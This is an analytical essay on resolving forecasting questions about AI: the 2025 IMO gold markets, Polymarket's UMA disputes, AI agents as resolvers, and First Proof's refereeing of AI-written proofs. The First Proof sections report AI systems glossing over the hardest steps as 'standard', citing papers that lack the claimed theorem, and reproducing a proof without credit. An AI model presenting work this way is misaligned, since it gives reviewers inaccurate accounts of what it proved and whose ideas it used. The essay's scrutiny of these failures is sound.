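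In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim, who also worked on the *Dictionary*, compares the problem to accounting. American accounting relies mostly on detailed rules, while international standards lean more on principles such as consistency and good faith. People prefer rules when they don't trust the judge or need to know the outcome in advance, but principles handle unforeseen cases better. Manheim argues that forecasters usually want clear rules because they are being scored, while the people who use the forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind. He proposes writing down principles alongside the rules, including that a question's intent should decide between readings when its wording is ambiguous.

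Manheim would not let intent overrule clear wording, so the fisherman would still settle the South China Sea question. The principles would have to be applied mostly earlier, when someone writes the question. Manheim's example is a US bill against straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. Asking whether that bill will pass with 51 Senate votes is precise, but gives the wrong answer if Congress puts its contents into a different bill. Asking whether "a bill such as" this one will become law is closer to the intent. Manheim admits, however, that this version is harder to settle and would be the worse question under Metaculus's current system.

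A commenter on Manheim's proposal replied that the harm from uncertainty about the verdict outweighs the benefit of a better verdict, and that wording which is clear to one person is often unclear to another. The second objection is hard to answer. People who scored the predictions in a 2016 survey of AI researchers disagreed about which milestones AI had reached. According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one of them marked "write good Python code" as false because the survey had specified a certain type of neural network working in a certain way. That reading of the text is defensible, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether AI can program.

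Metaculus's questions about general AI attract both complaints. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small Manifold market, raises the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still meet the criteria. Traders put the chance that the criteria were too weak at 76%. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, which avoids the rigid definition but leaves traders guessing how one person will feel. People also quote Metaculus's date as a forecast of AI that is better than humans at every relevant task, although the criteria don't require that.

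In mid-2026, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a less demanding question, was still open with a forecast of September 2027, although ProofCouncil was already passing some of First Proof's research problems. A question can stay open because no system is good enough or because nobody has run the exact tests, and readers can't tell which from the forecast date. Parallel's *Open Problems* considers numbering the *Dictionary*'s different meanings of AGI, which would at least show readers which one a forecast used.

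### One question under three rules

People could disagree about how to resolve the question "Will an AI produce an important new idea in alignment research by 2028?" Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The question doesn't specify what counts as important or new, how much of the idea has to come from the AI, or whether "by 2028" includes 2028. Only the deadline is easy to clarify, so I will use the end of 2027.

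A fixed rule might require that an alignment paper's authors credit an AI with the main idea and that the paper have at least 100 citations on Google Scholar by the deadline. Anyone could check this in minutes. But the authors might exaggerate the AI's role for publicity, and other researchers might cite the paper mainly to refute it. An important idea published in November 2027 would have no time to collect citations, and a company might keep a better idea secret. Citation counts can also differ from expert opinion, as they did at NeurIPS. A looser rule would count more genuine cases but give the authors more control over the outcome. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #4* would accept a human author's statement that they would have listed the AI as a co-author if it were human.

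Instead, a named alignment researcher could decide in January 2028. She could discount exaggerated credit and recognise an idea that few people had cited yet. But forecasters would then be predicting her opinion, which might depend on whether she works for the company that built the AI or favours a rival approach. Peer reviewers often disagree, so the choice of judge could easily decide the outcome. She might also drop out, and Metaculus reserves the right to replace council members, in which case a year spent studying her views would no longer help forecasters. Publishing her verdicts on ten older ideas before forecasting opens would make her more predictable but would not reduce her bias.

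A panel reduces the influence of any one judge, but by less than one might hope when experts are divided. Suppose 40% of qualified researchers would vote yes on a question. If judges are chosen at random, a single judge would vote yes 40% of the time, a majority of a five-judge panel 32% of the time, and a majority of a 21-judge panel 17% of the time.

With a panel, unlike a single judge, the answer can also depend on whether members vote on the whole question or on each condition separately. Suppose five members must decide whether an idea is important, new and mainly the AI's own work. One member thinks it is unimportant, another thinks it is old, a third credits the human researchers, and the other two accept it on all three counts. Each condition would pass by four votes to one, but a vote on the whole question would fail because only two members think the idea meets all three. The criteria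 have to specify which vote counts.

A combined rule would work better than any of the three alone. A panel could use work logs saved before the deadline to determine what the AI contributed, vote separately on novelty and importance, and publish each member's votes. Experts could still disagree about importance, but the panel would no longer have to guess who had the idea.

### AI models as writers and resolvers

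In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI models both write and resolve questions. In autumn 2025, AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 remained.

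In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and a fourth, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, handled the 131 on which they weren't unanimous. Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions (4.7%). The third had different instructions and disagreed with each of them on about 100 (6.7%). The wording of a prompt therefore affects the verdict even on questions chosen for their clarity.

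An expert forecaster checked 100 of the verdicts and found four mistakes. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have voided. The system voided only one of the three questions in the sample that needed it, and the Gemini agents alone would have voided none of the 1,499 questions. The agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Failing to void badly written questions is a serious weakness in a resolver, because voiding protects forecasters from losing points on them.

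Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed voiding, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus. They checked only 100 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be from 1.1% to 8.4%, and the advantage over Metaculus is uncertain. The savings in labour are clearer, since careful checking took a person 13 minutes per question, close to Metaculus's limit. But the questions were mostly about politics, regulation and markets, and the filters removed those that looked hard to settle. The agents' accuracy of about 95% on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence of how well they would judge an important new idea in alignment.

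*My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* suggests that standardised AI procedures could resolve subjective questions too. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* is due to be resolved by asking three leading AIs whether developers have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. The prompt was published in advance, so forecasters can test it on today's models, which gives them more practice than a human judge would normally allow. But they can't test it on the models that will resolve the question, and the question's creator still has to choose which three to ask.

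## Disputed resolutions on Manifold and Polymarket

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), high-school students try to solve six problems worth seven points each over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about how soon an AI could win a gold medal there. Christiano gave it an 8% chance by 2025 and Yudkowsky at least 16%. They bet their reputations rather than money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed that a gold should count as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's judgment, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability.

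A Manifold user turned the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano into a question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve as yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Forecasters had to work out what each would accept, and the two had described different events. Yudkowsky predicted that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. The IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems, requires developers to release their AI openly before the Olympiad begins. Yudkowsky disliked this rule because a prediction could then fail even if the capability existed. Christiano meant an AI built before the Olympiad that could win gold under its time limits. An AI built in October 2025 that solved July's problems would fit Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

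In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader argued that a new model should count if it earned gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another objected that its developers would have built it after the 2024 Olympiad. Christiano said he would now judge only by the 2025 contest. Someone else worried that one of the two bettors might claim he had been right in spirit but had lost by the letter of the bet.

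Christiano later posted detailed terms, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) called thorough. The AI had to keep to the students' time limits and submit a single proof for each problem, with no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. Christiano was more lenient about marking and would accept a company's own grades if they looked defensible, because he did not want to "quibble with 6 points vs 7 points". If the grading was seriously uncertain, he would resolve the bet to his own probability that the Olympiad's judges would have given enough full marks for a gold.

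### Two ways of grading the proofs

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. The threshold for gold was 35, so either model would have missed it by losing one point on any of those five problems.

OpenAI arranged its own grading. According to its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists marked each proof independently, and scores became final once all three agreed. The announcement gives only the agreed total, not how often the three differed at first. One commenter complained that OpenAI was "awarding gold to themselves" and suspected that fairer judges might have deducted enough points to deny it the medal, but still accepted that the model was roughly at that level.

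OpenAI also published the proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a commentary on the results, argues that someone would probably have noticed any mistake that cost points. The proofs were hard to read, though. The computer scientist Ernest Davis compared them to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Another reader found one of them impenetrable but thought Google's proof of the same result was good. Poor writing gives a grader some discretion, because a badly explained step is hard to tell from a missing one.

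The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said that graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader nevertheless objected to all claims of "officially graded" AI solutions, arguing that consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from using a process endorsed by everyone who led the problem-setting and marking. The grader names no company, and Dolinar's public confirmation is better support than a couple of individual graders could provide. But employees of one AI company did approach individual graders after the closing ceremony, bringing laptops to a dinner and asking graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

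Even perfect grading can't show how a company produced its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students would score much higher if they had several days, textbooks, hints or a team leader who submitted only the best of six answers. A team that did badly could also withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results unless the companies had disclosed their methods before the competition. DeepMind gave its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general tips. Christiano's terms did not forbid this. They also let any number of companies try, and one success was enough to settle the bet.

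The Manifold price was 45% shortly before the Olympiad and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The question then resolved as yes, with Christiano confirming. Either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's word was enough under the question's rule. Christiano had bet against a gold medal, so his concession is more convincing than a claim of victory from Yudkowsky would have been.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes the outcome as less than clear-cut because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved problem six. But he had made a separate prediction about the hardest problem, giving an AI a 4% chance of solving it, and the Manifold question was about the medal.

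The verdict was fair but not very informative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates the five solved problems as no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth as much harder than any they had solved. Christiano had thought beforehand that in 10% to 20% of years, the types of problem most suited to machines would be enough for a gold. Forecasters were therefore predicting which problems would be chosen as well as how much AI would progress.

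### One result, different verdicts

Other questions about the same Olympiad had different outcomes, because their authors required different things.

| Question | What counted as yes | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, based on the bet | An AI built before the Olympiad could win gold | Christiano or Yudkowsky | Yes |
| Manifold, public models only | An AI available to the public before the Olympiad won gold | The question's creator | No |
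| Polymarket | Either of two AI contests showed that an AI had won | The contests' organisers, through their published results | Late trades put "no" at 99.9 cents |

The creator of *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* relied on MathArena, an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. Other people had reported getting Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five problems with elaborate prompts. The creator doubted that a prompting strategy devised without knowledge of the solutions could close such a large gap, but offered a test of this judgment. If the same strategy and models also reached gold or near-gold on the 2026 problems, everyone who had bet on yes would receive twice what they would have won.

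Polymarket users traded about $1 million in *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a market on whether any AI "gets a gold medal". Its rules named two contests for AI systems, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, as the resolution sources, but OpenAI and DeepMind had won neither. Someone who correctly predicted the July results and bet yes on both sites could have won on Manifold but lost on Polymarket.

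Other platforms also had to choose whether to resolve their markets on a capability or a prize. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* depended on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) kept the openness requirement that Yudkowsky had disliked. Polymarket used the same two sources again for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, where some traders paid 82 cents for a yes share.

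### How a Polymarket dispute works

Polymarket uses a system called UMA to settle most of its questions. In the first half of 2025 it worked like this:

1. Someone proposed an outcome and posted a bond, which they would lose if the proposal turned out to be wrong.
2. Anyone could challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size, usually within two hours. If nobody did, the outcome became final.
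3. After a challenge, the system discarded the proposal and asked for a new one.
4. If someone challenged the new proposal too, holders of the UMA token voted. Each vote counted in proportion to the tokens behind it, and voters kept their choices secret until voting closed.
5. The winning side of the challenge received its bond back and part of the loser's. Voters in the majority earned tokens, and those in the minority lost a small fraction of theirs.

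Secret voting stops people from copying early votes, but token holders discuss disputes publicly beforehand, so their votes aren't independent. The penalty also gives them a financial reason to predict the majority, whether or not it is right. Someone who believes an event didn't happen, but expects most others to vote yes, has an incentive to vote yes.

In March 2025, token holders settled a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They voted yes, although the countries had not signed a deal. Press reports said that one holder had used three accounts to cast about a quarter of the votes. Chronomancy's *The Resolution Problem*, which promotes a rival way of settling questions, blames manipulation by someone with a concentrated position. But other holders must also have voted yes to form a majority, and some may have done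 so to avoid the penalty for voting with the minority. Polymarket refused to give refunds.

Voters in this system can bet on the question they are deciding. Suppose a voter owns $2 million of tokens and will receive $500,000 if the answer is yes. If the penalty for losing a vote is 0.1%, a dishonest vote risks only $2,000, so it pays if it raises the chance of a yes by more than 0.4 percentage points. The main deterrent is that a scandal could lower the tokens' value, but the voter would need to expect a 25% fall to lose as much as the bet could win.

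Disputes can arise even when no voter is dishonest. Another Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Chronomancy puts the amount traded at more than $100 million. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. But the rules did not define "suit" and required a consensus of credible reporting. After challenges, token holders voted to resolve the question as "no". Everyone had seen the same photographs, so the dispute was about what "suit" meant and how many news outlets make a consensus.

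Chronomancy exaggerates in saying that every major controversy in prediction markets is a failure of resolution and not of manipulation. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 Polymarket contracts, each of which settled automatically on the price of bitcoin after five minutes. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on a large exchange in the final seconds, followed by sharp price reversals. This suggests that traders were moving the price of bitcoin to win their bets. Traders can still manipulate what an automatic settlement measures, even though there is no resolver to bribe or persuade.

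Play money doesn't remove the temptation either. The *Forecasting newsletter* describes a Manifold user who lost borrowed play money on elections, then tried to get a Canadian election question resolved wrongly to clear his debt. The platform reversed his transfers, and he ended up 5 million in debt.

### What a resolver does to a price

Traders who expect mistakes will adjust their bets. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.30. If it happens, the resolver says yes 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the resolver still says yes 15% of the time. A contract that pays $1 for a yes should then cost

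0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15 = $0.375

A reader who knows both of the resolver's rates can calculate the event's probability from the price: (0.375 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.30. Without those rates, the price is ambiguous, because a perfect resolver and an event with a probability of 0.375 would produce the same price.

Forecasters also score worse if they report their honest probability of the event instead of predicting how the resolver will rule. One common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. In this example, a forecast of 0.30 has an average penalty of 0.240, compared with 0.234 for a forecast of 0.375. The difference is small, but it favours people who study the resolver.

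The distortion is much worse for rare events. With the same resolver, an event with a probability of 0.02 should trade at 0.165, about eight times its true probability, and only 11% of yes verdicts would be correct. Questions about major research breakthroughs often concern unlikely events, so a resolver who is too easily impressed could make those events look far more likely than they are.

Voiding a question can distort prices too, even though it returns everyone's money. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay on Manifold, gives the example of someone who creates a question about whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on yes. The creator wins if aliens arrive, and otherwise can claim that the wording was ambiguous and void the question. Suppose traders know that a creator will void a question half the time when the event doesn't happen. If the event has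 a probability of 0.30, the fair price rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 0.46.

The essay recommends voiding a question only when the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whatever happened. Otherwise, it is often better to resolve an unclear question to a probability, such as 75% yes, as Christiano planned to do if the Olympiad grading was uncertain. This avoids forcing a mixed result into yes or no, but it gives the resolver even more discretion, with a hundred possible verdicts instead of two.

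### How many disputes are tolerable?

Forecasters on the forum LessWrong have argued about whether prediction markets can work well if about 5% of questions end in dispute. Those who say yes argue that traders can allow for the risk in their prices. They add that many ordinary transactions fail about that often, and that someone who bets on 10,000 questions will win some of the 500 disputed ones and lose others. The main drawback would be a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

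Critics reply that financial markets rely on much lower failure rates. They compare a disputed market to a share that has a 5% chance of tracking something irrelevant instead of the company's value. When its price falls, investors can't easily tell whether the company is in trouble. Disputes also discourage traders from correcting price differences between platforms. If yes trades at 70% on one platform and 80% on another, a trader would normally buy yes on the cheaper one and no on the other for a safe profit, but could lose both bets if the platforms resolve the question differently. On the Olympiad questions, a trader who bought yes on Polymarket and no on Manifold would have lost both.

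A random 5% error rate would do little harm to most prices. If resolvers settled 5% of questions by tossing a coin, a true probability of 0.30 would become a price of 0.31, although a probability of 0.01 would become about 0.035. Real disputes are not random, however, and critics argue that they are concentrated in controversial questions, where people most need a trustworthy answer. Traders can protect themselves by spreading bets over thousands of questions, but someone who reads a single forecast has no such protection.

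The rates are mostly guesses. One participant estimated that Polymarket has 3 to 10 ambiguous resolutions a year among more than 1,000 markets, or roughly 0.3% to 1%. Another guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold are ambiguous enough to change a forecast by more than ten percentage points. Many questions about AI benchmarks, for example, leave unclear whether a model may search the web or take a majority vote over several attempts. These guesses measure different things, since a question can be ambiguous without anyone disputing the result.

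Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus voided about 8% of its questions, which is the closest thing to a measured rate of disputed resolutions. This figure excludes disputed questions that Metaculus settled as yes or no, and includes questions it voided without any dispute.

Counting questions also gives a small market the same weight as a huge one. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* reported a dispute over bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, on which people had traded more than $170 million. That is about 170 times the amount traded on Polymarket's 2025 Olympiad question.

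## First Proof and the refereeing of AI proofs

First Proof's problems come from research rather than the Olympiad, and their solutions are unpublished, so an AI system can't look them up. The project ran three rounds, in February, June and October 2026, and its organisers changed the grading each time.

For the February round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own work, each with a known proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas from larger projects. They posted encrypted answers, let anyone try the questions with any AI system, and revealed the answers on 13 February. They set no formal grading scheme. They explained that a question can have several correct proofs or several counterexamples, so comparing an answer with the author's is not enough to grade it, and an expert has to read it.

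Participants ran their own tests and discussed the results online, and nobody verified how much people had helped the AI systems. Informal consensus among the participants determined whether an answer counted as correct.

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) count six of the ten problems as solved by Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They asked experts to assess the answers and counted a problem as solved if most of the experts who assessed its answer approved it. The experts disagreed about one of the six, which asks whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces can always be smoothed. If the rule had required unanimity, the count would have been five.

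### Thirty referees and four grades

For June the organisers ran the tests themselves. Contributors supplied a proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked, and wrote a statement in advance about how novel and difficult the problem was. They also tried their problems on several AI models that would not retain the data. The organisers dropped two candidate problems at this stage, one because it reduced immediately to a published result and the other because an AI search turned up a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

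The organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, meaning software that calls AI models many times and organises their work on a task. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, UCLA's Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem, which left 39 answers to grade:

1. The organisers, who also served as editors, labelled the answers with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Only they knew which system had written which answer.
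2. They assigned each answer to two or three of the thirty referees, depending on how intricate it looked.
3. Each referee wrote a report and recommended one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Correctness carried the most weight, but referees also commented on novelty, writing and citations.
4. The editors read the reports and gave each answer a single verdict.

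The top two grades counted as a pass, so the most important boundary was between minor and major revisions. The editors' test was whether a competent mathematician could make the fix without anyone needing to review it. This test measures how far an answer is from a correct proof, which can be very different from how bad the mistake looks. The result also depends on the referee, because an expert who sees at once how to fill a gap will call it minor, while one who doesn't see how will call it major.

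Nature described the June round as the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the models' training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The round also produced an unusually good record of how referees judge AI research. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every referee's recommendation beside the editors' verdict. Of the 100 recommendations, 44 were passes.

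In 38 of 39 cases, referees agreed on whether the answer should pass. That gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96, compared with a kappa of about a third for the NeurIPS committees and an average of 0.17 for journal reviewers. Treating the four grades as separate categories lowers alpha to 0.74, but no two referees of the same answer were more than one grade apart. The list differs from the editors' summaries in a few details, such as whether one referee called an answer flawless or asked for minor revisions, but these don't change which answers passed.

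Agreement was easier because the referees concentrated on correctness, which has a right answer, and because some of them compared the AI answers with the contributor's own proof. Many answers also failed obviously. Momus tried to prove that the answer to one question was no, when it is yes, and another of its answers included two inequalities that a simple change of scale disproves. But obvious failures explain only a little of the agreement, because alpha is still 0.95 with all of Momus's answers excluded.

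It is less clear how independent the recommendations were, since the referees worked side by side. Those who graded ProofCouncil's matroid proof spent a long time trying to fill its gap and came up with some ideas for how to do it. People who have worked on a problem together are likely to judge it alike, even if they try to make up their own minds.

### Missing steps

The grading rules left the most discretion over answers that had a plausible plan but lacked the hardest step. In ProofCouncil's matroid proof, the missing step was a supposed fact that appears nowhere in the literature. Two of the three referees recommended major revisions and the third recommended rejection. The editors rejected the proof.

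ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a similar mistake in a proof about von Neumann algebras, which are infinite-dimensional analogues of matrix algebras. One referee placed the answer "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection" because it cited a paper for the main technical result without indicating how to apply it. Another noted that two central lemmas still needed correct proofs, but chose major revisions because the rest of the strategy seemed coherent. All three referees ended up recommending major revisions, and the editors agreed.

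The two verdicts may differ because of what mathematicians already knew. One referee of the von Neumann algebra proof knew that its approach works, although completing it takes much more argument. Nobody had proved the fact missing from ProofCouncil's matroid proof. If somebody had published a proof of that fact, the same matroid proof might well have passed, because replacing a wrong citation with a right one is a minor revision. A grade can therefore depend on the existing literature as well as on the answer.

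Neither decision changed the score, because major revisions and rejection both count as failure. UCLA's solution to a topology problem was the only answer that some referees passed and others failed. The problem was to determine whether a certain space, built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word, can always be shrunk to a point. UCLA's system correctly showed that the answer is no, but its write-up was far too long and relied on the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees assumed it referred to a condition in the problem statement, and under that reading the proof was correct.

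According to Abouzaid and colleagues, this was the only answer that the referees agreed was correct but unfit for publication. Two referees recommended minor revisions and one major revisions. It passed, in line with the editors' rule that a comprehensible, correct solution could not be graded below minor revisions. But "comprehensible" leaves room for discretion, and a referee who refused to guess what "admissible" meant could reasonably have failed the answer.

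| Answer | Referees recommended | Editors decided |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, matroids | Major, major, reject | Reject |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, von Neumann algebras | Major, major, major | Major revisions |
| UCLA, topology | Minor, minor, major | Minor revisions |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, topology | Flawless, minor, minor | Essentially flawless |
| Momus, topology | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor revisions |

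ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus received identical recommendations on the topology problem but different verdicts. Referees praised ChatGPT's answer as close to how mathematicians write, and complained about Momus's notation and odd phrases such as "it structurally mandates". The editors evidently considered the referees' reasons rather than just counting votes, which is sensible, but they also knew which system had written each answer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given First Proof unrestricted donations, although the organisers did not use this money to pay the editors. Hiding the systems' names until the verdicts were final would have removed any doubt about whether the names influenced the editors.

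Another judgment call, about how much of a problem an answer has to solve, did affect the score. One problem in probability theory involved several coins whose weights add up to 1, each landing heads with probability *p*. It asked for which values of *p* the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least *p*, with probability at least *p*. The contributors had proved only that the inequality holds for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that it holds up to 1/3.

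ProofCouncil found a different partial answer. It proved the inequality for every value 1/n, where n is a positive integer, and for 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on, and found counterexamples for all other values between 1/3 and 1. All three referees recommended minor revisions, and the editors passed it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to cover every value up to 1/3 and failed, because its two key lemmas weren't in the sources it cited and one of them was close to an open conjecture.

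Passing a partial answer was reasonable, since a rule requiring a complete one would have failed the contributors too. But the editors rejected ProofCouncil's partial answer to a geometry problem, even though it went beyond the existing literature and was clearly presented as incomplete. The difference is that the geometry problem asked for a proof of one particular statement. How a contributor words a question can therefore decide whether partial progress counts.

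### Why checking took so much work

In an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, names "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings of the June round. Referees noticed that AI systems often explained routine steps in great detail and then skipped the most difficult one, sometimes by calling it standard. A reader who gets tired halfway through such a proof is likely to miss the skipped step.

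Some errors were easy to overlook, even for mathematicians. In a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem as if it held everywhere, but it holds only "almost everywhere", which permits a negligible set of exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the problem's main difficulty. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the geometry problem had a simpler error. It attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, and deduced the required result in a few steps. Guth's paper doesn't contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement to be proved. Someone who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the rest.

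Formal proofs would have spared the referees much of this work, but First Proof asked for ordinary mathematical papers. Thirty experts each had to write roughly three reports, and the organisers gave them modest research funding in return.

### Proofs with uncredited ideas

Three of the four systems passed a problem about Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a paper strip after a half-twist. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that the strip's length must be more than √3 times its width. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced smooth bending with maps that stretch and shrink triangles, so that an AI couldn't apply the published theorem directly and would have to find its own proof or translate his. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could do this fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years.

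All three successful systems translated Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil never cited his paper. UCLA's system cited two older works on the subject but not Schwartz's, even though it used the same labels as he did. One referee, evidently Schwartz, called this omission "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background for the second half of its answer, although the first half was the one that followed it closely. It also credited another mathematician with a result he hadn't proved.

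The organisers wrote that a human who submitted work like this would have been accused of plagiarism. But every answer passed with minor revisions, because the editors' test measures only how much work remains. Any competent author can add a missing citation, and nobody needs to check the mathematics again afterwards, so the test treats plagiarism as a small repair.

That is defensible if the aim is to find out whether AI can produce correct proofs, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether AI can come up with the ideas. ProofCouncil's solution to the heat equation problem used a different approach from the contributors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called it essentially flawless. This solution and ProofCouncil's uncredited adaptation of Schwartz's proof each added one point to its score.

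Counting solved problems also ignores how hard each one was for people. The topology problem took its contributors a few hours, and all four systems passed it. A problem about lattices took its contributors four or five months of serious effort, and two systems gave essentially flawless answers. Guth's geometry problem took about two weeks of part-time work, and every system failed. With so few problems this is only suggestive, but the time a problem took people seems a poor guide to whether an AI will solve it.

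### Six passes or seven?

In June the editors gave ProofCouncil six passing verdicts. UCLA's system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each received five, and Momus received one. Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems.

In October, First Proof (2026) announced in a press release that ProofCouncil had answered nine problems correctly and OpenAI's model seven, each two more than before. This implies June scores of seven and five. The editors' June verdicts did give OpenAI's model five, but they gave ProofCouncil six.

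The extra point probably comes from the lattice problem, for which ProofCouncil submitted nothing because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers had used up the time the harness allowed. The editors considered it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade, because it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem, and ChatGPT's answer to this one was essentially flawless. The press release doesn't explain the figure, though, and someone may instead have confused ProofCouncil's score with the number of problems the systems solved between them, which was seven.

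The editors' guess about the missing answer may well be right, but it is a forecast, not a grade. Momus also had technical trouble. Its developers reported signs that a timing fault had corrupted at least four of its calls to the underlying model, but nobody added points to its score to compensate. ProofCouncil improved by three problems between June and October, according to the published verdicts.

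### Separate scores and a penalty for wrong answers

In the October round, referees began giving separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The organisers also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for an unanswered problem, and an answer counted as correct if its referees' scores averaged at least 0.5.

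Thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade anonymised answers from five systems, with two or three referees for each answer. The problems were new, and contributors' proofs could now be up to 12 pages long.

| System | AI models used | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
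| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every answer from Humanize contained major errors, and the referees generally found it less capable than the leading model of December 2025. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. ProofCouncil solved two more, but cost $1,888 instead of $36.

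Separate scores can handle the kinds of answers that caused trouble in June. A correct but almost unreadable proof can get a high mark for correctness and a negative one for exposition, so the editors no longer need a floor to protect it. An answer that borrows a proof without credit can lose marks for attribution. Writing remained a weakness even for the best system, ProofCouncil, which had negative average exposition scores on a third of its answers.

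But the headline results count only correctness. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers were correct, and nine of ProofCouncil's. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. If a pass had also required adequate citations, Astra could have scored at most four and ProofCouncil at most seven.

The headline count also weakens the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system built to maximize its average score should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. But a system built to maximize its number of correct answers should attempt everything, because the count treats wrong answers and blanks the same. Siege got three of the five problems it answered right, and declining the other five could only lower its place in the table above.

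Averaging gives a single unconvinced referee a lot of power. If two referees give full marks, a third can still fail the answer by scoring it below −0.5, which brings the average below 0.5. When there are only two referees and one gives full marks, any negative score from the other is enough. That may be a good rule for proofs, since one referee who has found a fatal error should outweigh two who missed it. It works less well if the dissenting referee has misunderstood the proof.

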